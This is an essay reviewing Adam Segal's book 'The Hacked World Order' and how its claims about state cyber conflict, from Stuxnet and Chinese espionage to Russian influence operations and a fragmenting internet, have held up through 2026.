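# Adam Segal's "The Hacked World Order": its claims about cyber conflict and how they have held up

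## What is the book's argument, and why does it begin in 2012?

Adam Segal's *The Hacked World Order* (2016) is about how governments use computer networks to attack, spy on, trade with and persuade one another. It argues that between June 2012 and June 2013, which Segal calls Year Zero, states began openly using the internet as an instrument of power and ended the hope that it would stay a free space outside ordinary geopolitics. The "hacked world order" is his name for the international system that followed. He expected the United States to lose much of its dominance online under this system, because other governments would divide the global network along national lines.

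Segal came to the subject from the study of China. He directs the digital and cyberspace policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, and his two earlier books were about Chinese and Asian technology. According to his CFR biography, he was also a senior adviser in the State Department's cyberspace bureau from April 2023 to June 2024, where he led work on US international cyberspace policy.

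PublicAffairs published *The Hacked World Order* in hardback in February 2016 and in paperback on September 26, 2017. Booksellers advertise the paperback as an updated edition, and it has 384 pages to the hardback's 320, but neither they nor the publisher describe what Segal added. CFR has posted the 2016 text of the first chapter on its website.

That chapter describes Year Zero, and chapter 2 covers what makes a state powerful online. The next six chapters cover recent history: disruptive attacks by Russia and North Korea (3), attacks meant to destroy equipment or kill people (4), espionage (5), American surveillance and Europe's desire for privacy and its own technology companies (6), propaganda on social media (7), and Brazil's campaign to reform global internet governance (8).

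### Year Zero

The year opens with a New York Times story published on June 1, 2012. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints extracts in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a teaching case on the law of war. Participants in a secret program code-named Olympic Games told the newspaper that President George W. Bush had begun computer attacks on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and that President Obama had accelerated them. The attacks used Stuxnet, malware (malicious software) built by the United States and Israel. Security companies had found and analyzed it in 2010 without establishing who made it.

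Segal calls this the first cyberattack that a state publicly admitted, but "admitted" is too strong. The same article relied on what insiders told a reporter, and it noted that the US government had never acknowledged using cyberweapons.

In Segal's account, Iran retaliated. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon corrupted tens of thousands of hard drives at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which had to replace 30,000 computers. It reached only office machines, so oil production continued. From September, a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed about two hundred attacks on almost fifty financial institutions, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. These were denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of computers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The group said it was acting alone, in anger at an anti-Islamic video. Another unknown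 group claimed responsibility for Shamoon. US officials believed Iran was behind both, and in October Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned business executives of a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

In Segal's account, China's role is theft. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published a report accusing Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army of a long espionage campaign against foreign companies. Segal mistakenly writes that the report blamed the unit for a recent break-in at the New York Times. Mandiant attributed that intrusion to a different Chinese group, as Lemos (2013) reported in *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks*. It blamed the unit for more than 140 other attacks since 2006, based on some 3,000 technical indicators and the intruders' tools and working habits. The error does little harm to Segal's point that a private company had done in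 public what an intelligence agency would once have done in secret.

In June 2013 Obama raised the hacking with China's president, Xi Jinping, at a meeting in California, and afterwards described "a very blunt conversation about cybersecurity". Two days before the meeting, the Guardian had published the first of the documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The documents showed that the agency collected records of Americans' phone calls, obtained foreigners' data from companies such as Google and Facebook, and copied traffic from the cables that cross the United States. It had also listened to the calls of the German chancellor, the Brazilian president and at least thirty other leaders. The leaks weakened Obama's complaint against China just as he was making it, and they soured relations with allies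 and Silicon Valley.

### Stuxnet, step by step

The book's argument relies on Stuxnet more than on any other event of the year, and outsiders have also examined Stuxnet the most closely. The control computers at Natanz were protected by an air gap, meaning they had no connection to the internet. The attackers began with a small program, called a beacon, to map how those computers ran the centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. They rehearsed the attack in American laboratories on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

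How the worm then crossed the gap has only been inferred. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that it must have traveled on a removable drive, perhaps carried by plant staff who had used infected personal computers. Segal, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of *The Hacked World Order*, suggested that a Siemens repairman might have carried it unwittingly. By Segal's count, the malware exploited five zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. One can sell for six figures on the black market, and even a state will usually use only one or two in an attack.

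The worm infected more than 300,000 machines in over a hundred countries but left nearly all of them unharmed, because it targeted a particular line of Siemens industrial controllers. According to Albright and colleagues, it also checked for frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, and acted only if it found enough of them from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian.

Stuxnet then sabotaged the centrifuges slowly and in a way designed to confuse. Iran's centrifuges have a nominal speed of about 1,064 turns a second. Stuxnet pushed them toward 1,410 for fifteen minutes, close to the speed at which an aluminum rotor flies apart, and then restored normal running. About 27 days later it slowed them almost to a stop for fifty minutes, brought them back up, and waited another 27 days before starting again. During the attacks it switched off the converters' alarms and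 sent the control room signals of normal operation that it had recorded during the weeks it lay idle. The planners hoped that the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes how, by late 2007, an earlier version was instead closing valves in six of the eighteen centrifuge groups in one section of the plant. Segal's chapter treats the two versions as one.

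The figure of 1,000 wrecked centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who derived it from international inspectors' reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009. By the end of January 2010 one section had suffered a major failure, and Iran replaced about 1,000 machines. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was no more than a reasonable explanation. Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway, at rates of up to ten percent a year, and nobody outside the plant could confirm that it used the converters the malware targeted. The New York Times account also gives a loss of nearly 1,000, but dates it about half a year later, to the summer of 2010, after the worm had escaped onto the internet.

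It is disputed whether any of this slowed Iran down. Segal reports that some US officials claimed a delay of eighteen months to two years, while some technical experts thought Iran had learned from the repairs how to run its centrifuges better. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went furthest, calling the evidence of damage circumstantial and concluding that the attack may have benefited Tehran on balance. Output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the machines were failing, and Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to figures published by the Cato Institute. That growth rules out a crippling blow, but it doesn't show how much faster the stockpile would have grown without the worm. Segal guesses that even a short delay gave sanctions time to work, and that the operation helped persuade Israel not to launch an air strike.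 His thesis holds even if the attack failed, because it depends only on a state having used code to break another state's machinery and the world having learned of it.

### Why 1947?

Segal compares Year Zero to 1947, the year in which historians say the two sides of the Cold War became clear, but he focuses mostly on the differences.

During the Cold War a government could estimate a rival's strength from its economy and military budget, and later from its missiles and bombers, but malware can't be counted this way. "You cannot march cyber weapons in a parade," Segal writes later in the book, a line quoted in Jeffrey I.'s 2018 review for the CIA's journal. Segal's own figures show how hard it is to measure cyber power. Chapter 1 gives about 29 countries with units dedicated to offensive operations, while an excerpt he published when the book came out gives 17 with offensive capabilities.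 A defender who finds the flaw that a cyber weapon exploits can also fix it, so a government that fears losing its best weapon has a reason to use it early in a crisis, an incentive that nuclear arsenals able to survive a first strike had removed.

A missile also has a visible launch point, whereas hackers can route an attack through several countries and imitate one another's methods. Attribution, or working out who carried out a cyberattack and for whom, can therefore go wrong. In April 2015, hackers took the French television channel TV5 Monde off the air. A group claiming to belong to the Islamic State took credit, but two months later investigators pointed to Russians. The year before, when hackers stole the details of 83 million households and small businesses from JPMorgan Chase, a former head of the NSA speculated that the Kremlin was responding to US sanctions. Segal concludes that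 probably no government was behind the theft. The arrests that followed, in Israel and Florida, were for securities fraud.

Mistakes like these matter because they weaken deterrence, which means preventing attacks by making attackers expect to fail or to do themselves more harm than good. A threat to retaliate does little to deter attackers if nobody knows whom to punish. Segal takes the high and rising number of attacks as evidence that hackers feared no consequences. He also acknowledges that attribution was improving. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the White House confidently named North Korea as the attacker.

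Segal thinks deterrence is eroding, yet he relies on it to explain why a Russian or Chinese attack on the US power grid is very unlikely. He argues that Washington would retaliate with cyber or conventional weapons, so neither government is likely to attack unless it sees its vital interests in danger. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true if fear of retaliation prevents the gravest attacks and does little to stop theft and disruption. The chapter never clearly makes this distinction.

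The last difference is that governments built and owned the nuclear arsenals, while private companies own most of the networks that states now fight over. More than 90 percent of US military and intelligence communications travel over commercial lines, and the US government can hardly attack, defend or spy without these companies.

### What stayed the same, and whether 2012 was a break

Segal still thinks the strong remain ahead of the weak. Breaking into a computer takes few resources, but designing an attack with real physical effect takes intelligence work and research that few attackers can manage. He lists four sources of cyber power: a large or technologically advanced economy, public institutions that can harness private companies, aggressive military and intelligence agencies, and an attractive story about what the internet is for. In 2016 he thought only the United States and China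 had all four. Russia had superb hackers but no technology industry to match. North Korea and Iran could make trouble well beyond their size, but in his scheme they were still far from being great powers.

Siri Strand (2016), who reviewed the book for the Norwegian journal *Internasjonal Politikk*, counted this emphasis on wealth, education and technology among its important contributions. She was less sure about treating 2012 as a turning point, and wrote that many specialists would object because security in cyberspace has developed more by evolution than by revolution.

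If Year Zero means the first serious state attack, 2012 is several years too late. There is plenty of evidence for this objection, some of it from Segal himself. He concedes on the first page that the United States used cyber weapons against Serbia in the 1990s and that hackers with suspected links to Russian intelligence got into the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008. The Olympic Games operation dates from 2006. At the book's launch, Segal said he had been most surprised in his research by how old the debates were, with some going back to the 1970s.

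Segal claims that in twelve months cyberattacks went from something states did quietly to a public strategy. There is decent evidence that this was deliberate policy in the United States. While the rest of the defense budget faced cuts, the Pentagon protected its spending on cyber operations, raised the number of troops at US Cyber Command from 900 to 4,900, and in late 2012 unveiled Plan X, a program to develop offensive tools. The claim that states acted publicly fits the evidence less well. Leaks exposed the two largest American operations of the year, and the attacks that officials traced to Iran were carried out under the names of previously unknown groups.

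Jeffrey I.'s reading avoids this difficulty. He has no doubt that foreign governments knew the broad outlines of American activity before the summer of 2012, but their voters did not. Once voters found out, leaders came under pressure at home to take positions on privacy, sovereignty and the uses of national power online. He too regards the conflicts themselves as largely extensions of older rivalries. On this reading, 2012 marks when cyber conflict entered ordinary politics, which Strand's specialists could accept without giving up their longer history.

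## Was the book right about how states would attack, spy and manipulate online?

Ten years of events have shown that Segal was mostly right about what governments would do online. His explanations of why they would act, or hold back, have held up less well.

### Espionage and the 2015 agreement

Segal calls spying and the theft of secrets the most common form of cyberattack. He writes in *Teaching Notes The Hacked World Order* that governments took to it so quickly because networks hold huge amounts of sensitive information and victims struggle to prove who broke in. American officials accepted that states spy on each other's governments and armed forces, as their own agencies did, but they wanted China to stop stealing business secrets for Chinese companies. In 2012 General Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, put American companies' losses at $250 billion in stolen information and $114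 billion in related costs. Segal repeats these figures without explaining how Alexander reached them.

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking for commercial advantage. Segal said at his book launch that he had long argued China would never sign such an agreement, because its system drew no line between spying for the state and spying for companies. China signed anyway, then made the same promise to Britain and to the G20 group of large economies. Interviewed by the Hoover Institution (2025), he suggested that Beijing probably negotiated partly because of leaks that Washington was considering sanctions on someone very senior who profited from the thefts.

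Early evidence on whether China complied was mixed. Security companies at first saw no decline in hacking, then saw some of it move from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. At a second launch event, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How States Maneuver in Cyberspace*, Segal pointed out that China's incentives hadn't changed, since it still wanted better technology and could easily steal it. Six years later, Segal wrote in *From Defending the Open Internet to Confronting the Reality* (2022) that China had resumed industrial espionage after a year-long pause. The agreement may have contributed less to that pause than it seems, because the Chinese army was becoming more professional at the time and had its own reasons to stop its hackers from making money on the side.

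The biggest Chinese intrusions since then would not have broken the agreement. Hackers took 60,000 State Department emails and got into the account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). In October 2024 the US government announced that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecommunications companies. Simmons (2025), in *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon*, names Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile among the victims, and USIP's *The Element of Surprise* counts at least nine. The hackers copied conversations and built the means to track American intelligence officers nationwide, according to Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*. Two years on, the US government still can't say with confidence that the hackers have gone, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor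 to the United States*.

Salt Typhoon was political and military espionage, which the United States also practices. Segal told Hoover that this makes it hard for Washington to condemn the hacking, and that Americans have to defend themselves better.

### Sabotage, and who holds back

At his book events in 2016, Segal said that perhaps five to seven states could cause physical damage with code. He rejected the idea of a "digital Pearl Harbor", a devastating attack out of the blue. He thought China and Russia had mostly shown restraint. North Korea and Iran had weaker capabilities but worried him more in some ways, because they were still finding out where the red line was. He also called Stuxnet the only known attack to have caused physical destruction, but Germany's federal cybersecurity office had reported in 2014 that hackers had damaged a blast furnace at a German steelworks.

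Russian attacks were already testing the claim about restraint. In December 2015, weeks before the book came out, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. Segal's first chapter mentions BlackEnergy, malware that Russian hackers had used for spying, and warns that they could reprogram it to cripple energy supplies. Investigators found BlackEnergy on the Ukrainian power companies' networks but could not establish its role in the blackout. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attacks on the grid.

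The same indictment covered NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread through the networks of multinational companies and wiped their computers, causing $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. Segal had feared something close to this when he wrote that an attack could do harm far beyond its target.

On the morning of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian military used, which also cut remote links to thousands of German wind turbines. But Russia has done most of its damage to Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones. Research on the earlier fighting gave some reason to expect that. *Invisible Digital Front* (Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, 2019) compared the timing of about 1,800 cyberattacks in Ukraine with some 26,000 military operations between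 2014 and 2016, and found that hacking by either side produced no discernible change in how the other side fought.

None of this contradicts Segal's claim as he made it. He was writing about a Russian or Chinese attack on the American power grid, where the attacker would have to fear American retaliation. Ukraine could not threaten Moscow in the same way, and Moscow evidently thought its vital interests were at stake there. The claim's weakness is that it is hard to refute, because an observer can nearly always decide afterwards that the interests behind an attack were vital.

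China has prepared for a destructive attack on American infrastructure but has not carried one out. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) traces the alarm to May 2023, when the US government warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had penetrated utilities and transport networks in the United States and Guam. Early the next year, American agencies and their closest intelligence allies concluded that the group was "pre-positioning", or gaining hidden access in peacetime so that it could disrupt or destroy systems in a major crisis. Segal told Hoover that in a conflict over Taiwan, this access could let China cause disorder in the United States and slow American decisions. He thinks it also deters the United States beforehand, because it shows American leaders that such a conflict would not stay in the western Pacific.

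Segal recognized this danger in his first chapter, which explains that a company may be unable to tell whether an intruder is stealing secrets or preparing for a later attack. At the book's launch, he imagined American and Chinese naval vessels colliding in the South China Sea and Chinese hackers then being found in the power grid. He also said he was most optimistic about the great powers reaching an agreement in this area, since each had reason to fear such intrusions, but no agreement has stopped Volt Typhoon.

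RUSI's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* slightly overstates how new the campaign was. It treats the campaign as completely new, arguing that China had spied and stolen but had no history of attacks that stop networks from working. But in 2016 Segal described how the Chinese government seemed to have diverted traffic from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, to knock out GitHub, a site that was helping people get around Chinese censorship.

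Iran has shown less restraint, as he expected. In July 2026, during the war with Iran, attackers exploited industrial controllers at water utilities in at least twelve American states, and some operators lost control of their systems and then water pressure. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) attributes these attacks to hackers backed by Iran and cites a newspaper report that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in August. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* reports that French authorities blamed Iran in November for resetting the temperature of hundreds of supermarket refrigerators, which spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros.

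### Has a cyberattack killed anyone?

In 2016 Segal wrote that "no one has ever died directly from an attack". The word "directly" makes this hard to disprove. In September 2020 ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to send a patient's ambulance to another city, and she died. German prosecutors concluded that the delay had not been decisive. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death during a 2024 attack on a laboratory company.

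Single cases rarely settle whether an attack killed someone, because the patients were already ill. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay instead studied death rates among hospital patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. About three in a hundred of these patients normally die in hospital, but during ransomware attacks about four in a hundred did. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. Criminals carry out most such attacks, so Segal's statement may still be true of states, but it is less reassuring than it was, especially as he told Hoover that Russia tolerates gangs that attack American hospitals.

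### Use it or lose it

Segal worried that cyber weapons would make crises more dangerous, because a government may strike early if it fears that its rival will fix the flaw its weapon exploits. He calls the weapons "one and done", since even a successful attack shows the victim what to repair. Each government also knows that its rival faces the same choice, which makes waiting look even riskier. Jeffrey I. draws the same conclusion in his review, and adds that misunderstanding and unintended escalation are most likely while states are still working out the rules.

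Some of Segal's own remarks in 2016 count against this. He mentioned an estimate that more than 90 percent of attacks exploit flaws that people could have patched but hadn't. If that is right, a weapon can remain useful long after it is exposed. Doubt about a weapon can also make a commander hesitate rather than hurry. Segal recalled that American planners had considered cyberattacks on Libya's air defenses and decided against them, partly because they couldn't be sure the attacks would work.

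Records of past operations show little escalation. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only about a third drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were minor. Their data leave out operations that stayed secret, and few of the cases arose in the kind of military crisis that Segal had in mind.

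*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) reports a war game in which 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams held a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams that held the cyber weapon, because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The players were not leaders facing a real nuclear war, but the result suggests that Segal was right about the danger and partly wrong about its cause. By 2022 he too was singling out attacks on nuclear command systems as a route to catastrophe.

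Volt Typhoon doesn't fit the use-it-or-lose-it logic well either. After Washington exposed the group in 2023, China did not hurry to use its access before defenders could close it off.

### Naming the attacker

In 2016 Segal thought governments were getting better at identifying who was behind cyberattacks, but slowly. Sony Pictures discovered the attack on its network on November 24, 2014, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea on December 19. Segal said the United States could identify an attacker with high confidence if it had enough time and resources. It would still struggle to establish who had given the order, and would have to decide how much secret intelligence to reveal as proof.

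Later cases bear this out, though attribution has improved more in detail than in speed. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack, almost four years after it happened. The same year they charged twelve GRU officers by name over the hacking of the Democratic Party. Western governments took more than two months to blame Russia publicly for the satellite attack of February 2022. It is also still difficult to tell whom hackers are working for. China's Ministry of State Security now hires private companies for some operations, and Segal says that some of these companies may steal industrial secrets for their own benefit.

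The book's larger point about attribution has held up less well. Segal argued that deterrence was failing because victims didn't know whom to punish. Victims now often do know, yet the attacks continue, so anonymity was evidently not the only thing protecting the attackers. Segal told Hoover in 2025 that charging individual hackers and sanctioning the companies that employ them is not effective. The companies do little business with the United States or can set up a front company, and the hackers are safe as long as they avoid countries that would arrest them. He still sees some use in public accusations, which warn other countries and show them what Washington considers unacceptable.

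### Trolls, leaks and the 2016 election

Influence operations, meaning campaigns to shape what people in another country believe or do, carried much less risk for the attacker than sabotage. According to Jeffrey I., the book presents Russia as especially aggressive in using them. It also says Russian leaders saw themselves as the victims of information attacks by Western media and campaign groups. Russia used paid commenters (trolls) and automated accounts (bots) to crowd out thoughtful conversation and spread confusion, rather than to win an argument, and the West had no coherent way of responding.

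That describes a good part of what Russia was doing in the United States as the book came out. The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company, had been creating fake American identities on social media since 2014. By September 2016, the wider project behind it had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million, according to a 2018 US indictment. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts may have reached 126 million people. Separately, GRU officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign and passed them to WikiLeaks, which published them before the vote.

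Segal had therefore identified the likely attacker, its methods and the lack of a Western answer. The book seems to leave out the combined use of hacking, leaking and trolling to influence an American presidential election. At his book launch he did discuss hackers, mainly groups outside government, who publish private documents, but he described them as a danger to individuals and organizations. One of his examples was Guccifer, a hacker who had exposed private pictures belonging to former President Bush. A few months later the GRU borrowed the name and leaked Democratic documents as "Guccifer 2.0". By September 2, 2016, two months before the election, Segal was discussing Russian political hacking with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

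Segal was right that such campaigns are cheap, but they are not necessarily effective. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers from nearly 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and the users who saw the most of these accounts' posts were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They did not measure the effect of the leaked emails, which received far more news coverage.

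The risk to Russia was modest too. Washington expelled 35 Russian officials, imposed sanctions and brought indictments. In 2018 it disrupted the Internet Research Agency's systems and sent some of its operators messages telling them to stop. Segal guesses that the operators "thought it was pretty funny". China used to concentrate online on praising its own government, but it has since begun to copy Russia's practice of inflaming American arguments.

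### Segal's assessment in 2026

In 2016 Segal ranked Russia's hackers as the most skilled and China's as the most persistent. In *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi wrote that China's hacking apparatus now rivals that of the United States in sophistication and scale. China can threaten the water, power, telecommunications and transport systems Americans depend on, and Washington lacks the defenses and the credible deterrent to change China's calculations. American offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns but have not done lasting damage to China's capacity to hack.

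This contrasts sharply with Segal's confidence in 2016 that Beijing knew Washington would retaliate for an attack on the grid. Both can still be true if fear of retaliation stops only the gravest attacks. The United States has clearly failed to deter intrusions. China has never cut off American power, perhaps because it fears retaliation, or perhaps because it has had no reason yet to try.

Politics has further weakened the American position. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, Segal complains that President Trump undermined any deterrent message by equating American and Chinese hacking. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had told Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". The federal agency responsible for protecting infrastructure has also lost staff and money, according to the Council's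 *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*.

Artificial intelligence has added to the urgency. Ferren and colleagues write that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The same models can help defenders repair software on a large scale, so the advantage should go to whichever country applies them to defense faster. Ferren and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only months.

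Segal returned to cyber conflict in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*, on December 2, 2026, after a month in which Microsoft's services, several airlines and banks, and the NSA's internal network had failed. He said AI lets hackers of all kinds find flaws and turn them into attacks faster and on a larger scale. Companies and governments know this, he said, so they are rushing to patch their systems, and hurried patches can themselves cause outages. He thought a hurried patch probably caused the Microsoft failure, whereas the FBI and the CIA seemed to have suffered intrusions, some of them apparently for espionage. Investigators were still working out who was responsible, which he said usually takes days or weeks.

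Segal said this reflected both the power of AI and the poor quality of software. A state willing to spend enough could always find a flaw eventually. But attackers no longer need elite skills to use the new tools, so the number of possible attackers is growing fast, his interviewer James Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* In 2016, Segal thought individuals capable of widespread destruction were ten to fifteen years away.

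That destruction has not happened. Lindsay noted that, by some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks had declined in recent months even as AI exposed more flaws, and that defenders might eventually get ahead. Large companies have the money and skills to patch quickly, but many smaller organizations and government agencies do not.

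## Was the book right that the internet would divide and US power over it would shrink?

Segal told American policymakers to prepare for a "nationally divided cyberspace" and warned that the United States might never again be as strong online as it was in 2016. The internet has divided much as he expected, though more in law, content and suppliers than in its basic technology. American diplomatic influence over the internet has shrunk, but American technology companies still dominate in most of the world.

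### Rival ideas of the internet

American governments of both parties promoted a single global network, run mainly by companies and engineers, with light regulation and data moving freely across borders. They argued that it let people speak and read freely and made countries richer. Segal cites a McKinsey study of thirteen countries that credited the internet with 7 percent of their growth over fifteen years. American officials also thought other governments would have to accept free expression along with the economic benefits. In 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, warned that countries restricting information risked walling themselves off from the next century's progress, as recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022).

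China and Russia promote cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may control the internet within its borders. States already regulate newspapers, broadcasters and banks on their territory, and supporters see no reason to treat websites differently. They add that the United States controlled the supposedly ungoverned internet. American companies dominated it, and until October 2016 the US Commerce Department oversaw ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates domain names. Supporters would rather settle questions of internet governance at the United Nations, where every government has a vote. The doctrine also suits rulers who fear their own citizens. At his book launch, Segal said China's main motive was to keep the Communist Party in power.

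Brazil, India and many European states fitted neither camp, because they objected to American surveillance but did not want Chinese censorship. After the Snowden leaks, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, canceled a summit with Obama and condemned the spying at the United Nations. Brazil also planned new cables so that its internet traffic would not have to pass through Miami. The Indian commentator Pratap Bhanu Mehta complained that Washington seemed to feel free to violate the privacy of other countries' citizens. European governments also had commercial grievances. A French official told Segal that American companies were the gatekeepers of the digital economy and kept European firms as subcontractors.

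These governments increasingly asked for "digital sovereignty", which usually means national control over data, infrastructure and technology suppliers. Segal calls the term evocative but vague. It can cover a privacy law, a subsidy for a local cloud company or a demand that police have access to messages. Governments can enforce such demands because nearly every part of the internet is in some state's territory. They can inspect a company's source code, arrest its staff or make it keep its servers in the country.

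### Three reasons for American decline

Segal gave three reasons why American power would shrink. First, China had more than 650 million internet users in 2016 and India had 350 million, and hundreds of millions more people in both countries would soon come online. Second, rivals would try to counterbalance American power, as states usually do with the strongest state. Third, the United States had hurt itself by collecting data to protect against terrorists at the expense of its other interests, and the resulting distrust made even allies want to depend on it less.

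The demographic argument has turned out to be the weakest. China's users helped create giant Chinese companies, but behind barriers that kept out most American competitors. India left its market much more open, and hundreds of millions of Indians now use WhatsApp and YouTube. New users therefore reduced American power mainly where a government kept American companies out.

Segal was right that other countries would try to counter US power over the internet, but he underestimated China, the strongest of them. At the book's launch, he doubted that China could build a truly innovative economy without an open society, repeating the argument of his previous book. By 2022, he described China as a global supplier of 5G telecommunications equipment, the home of TikTok and a competitor in artificial intelligence.

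The damage from surveillance is easiest to trace in European law. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought a case after reading about Snowden's documents, and in 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. It struck down the replacement in 2020. Both times, the court found that the agreement did not adequately protect Europeans from American surveillance. A third agreement took effect in 2023 and survived a challenge in a lower EU court in September 2025.

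### How far the internet has divided

China had blocked foreign websites for years before the book came out. A 2017 cybersecurity law went further, requiring operators of important infrastructure to store certain data in China, and two laws in 2021 added controls on sending data abroad. China has also promoted its methods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations task force, it has held meetings and seminars on internet control with at least thirty countries, and Egypt, Vietnam and Zimbabwe are among those that have proposed or passed similar rules. In 2024, however, Chinese regulators relaxed some of the limits on sending data abroad, which foreign businesses had found burdensome.

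Russia's internet stayed fairly open until the Moscow protests of 2012, after which the government blocked and censored more. A 2019 law requires annual tests of whether the country can disconnect from the global network. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia banned Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Western companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, added to the division by ending sales or shutting down services in Russia, and two American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, disconnected from Russian networks. Since September 2025, Russia has required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app.

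European rules have a different purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people more control over their personal data, and Brazil, Japan, South Africa and South Korea have used it as a model. A law that many countries copy can make the internet more uniform. But European regulation also provokes conflict with Washington. In June 2026, *Why Today's Tech War Needs Yesterday's History* cited President Trump's threat to put 100 percent tariffs on European countries that tax American technology companies' digital services.

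The United States has adopted some of the controls it used to criticize. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and in January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over. ChinaFile's *A Clash of Cyber Civilizations* (2018) contrasted China with democracies that had rarely needed the term "cyber sovereignty". Democracies still seldom use it, but they now make some of the same claims as China about foreign apps and data.

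Internet shutdowns have become more common too. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, shutdowns occurred in 28 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India, a democracy, had 65. Access Now's count for Russia is only 20 because the organization is still trying to verify what may be thousands of disruptions there.

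These figures are better evidence of repression than of a permanently divided internet. Access Now counts both complete blackouts and the blocking of a single platform, and many shutdowns affect one region briefly. The Council on Foreign Relations task force used the figures loosely in 2022, when it said that more and more states were choosing to disconnect entirely from the global internet. It cited 196 shutdowns in 25 countries in 2018 and 182 in 34 countries in 2021, so the practice had spread but the total had fallen. The increase since then is harder to dismiss, and 75 shutdowns were still in force at the start of 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat*, published in December 2026, puts internet freedom at its lowest level since at least 2011, even though more people than ever are online.

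### The contest at the United Nations

Governments were already openly disagreeing in Year Zero about who should make the rules for the internet. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 governments signed new telecommunications regulations. The United States and many of its allies rejected them because they feared the regulations would give governments more say over the internet. Segal expected the Snowden leaks to help China, Russia and many developing countries argue for UN supervision.

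Governments that want the UN to have a larger role in cyberspace have gained some ground. Russia started the campaign for a UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Human rights groups warned that it would help governments pursue critics across borders. More than sixty countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and many European states, but the United States did not. In July 2025, governments also agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on state behavior in cyberspace, replacing a series of temporary groups. The forum inherited voluntary norms that it has no power to enforce.

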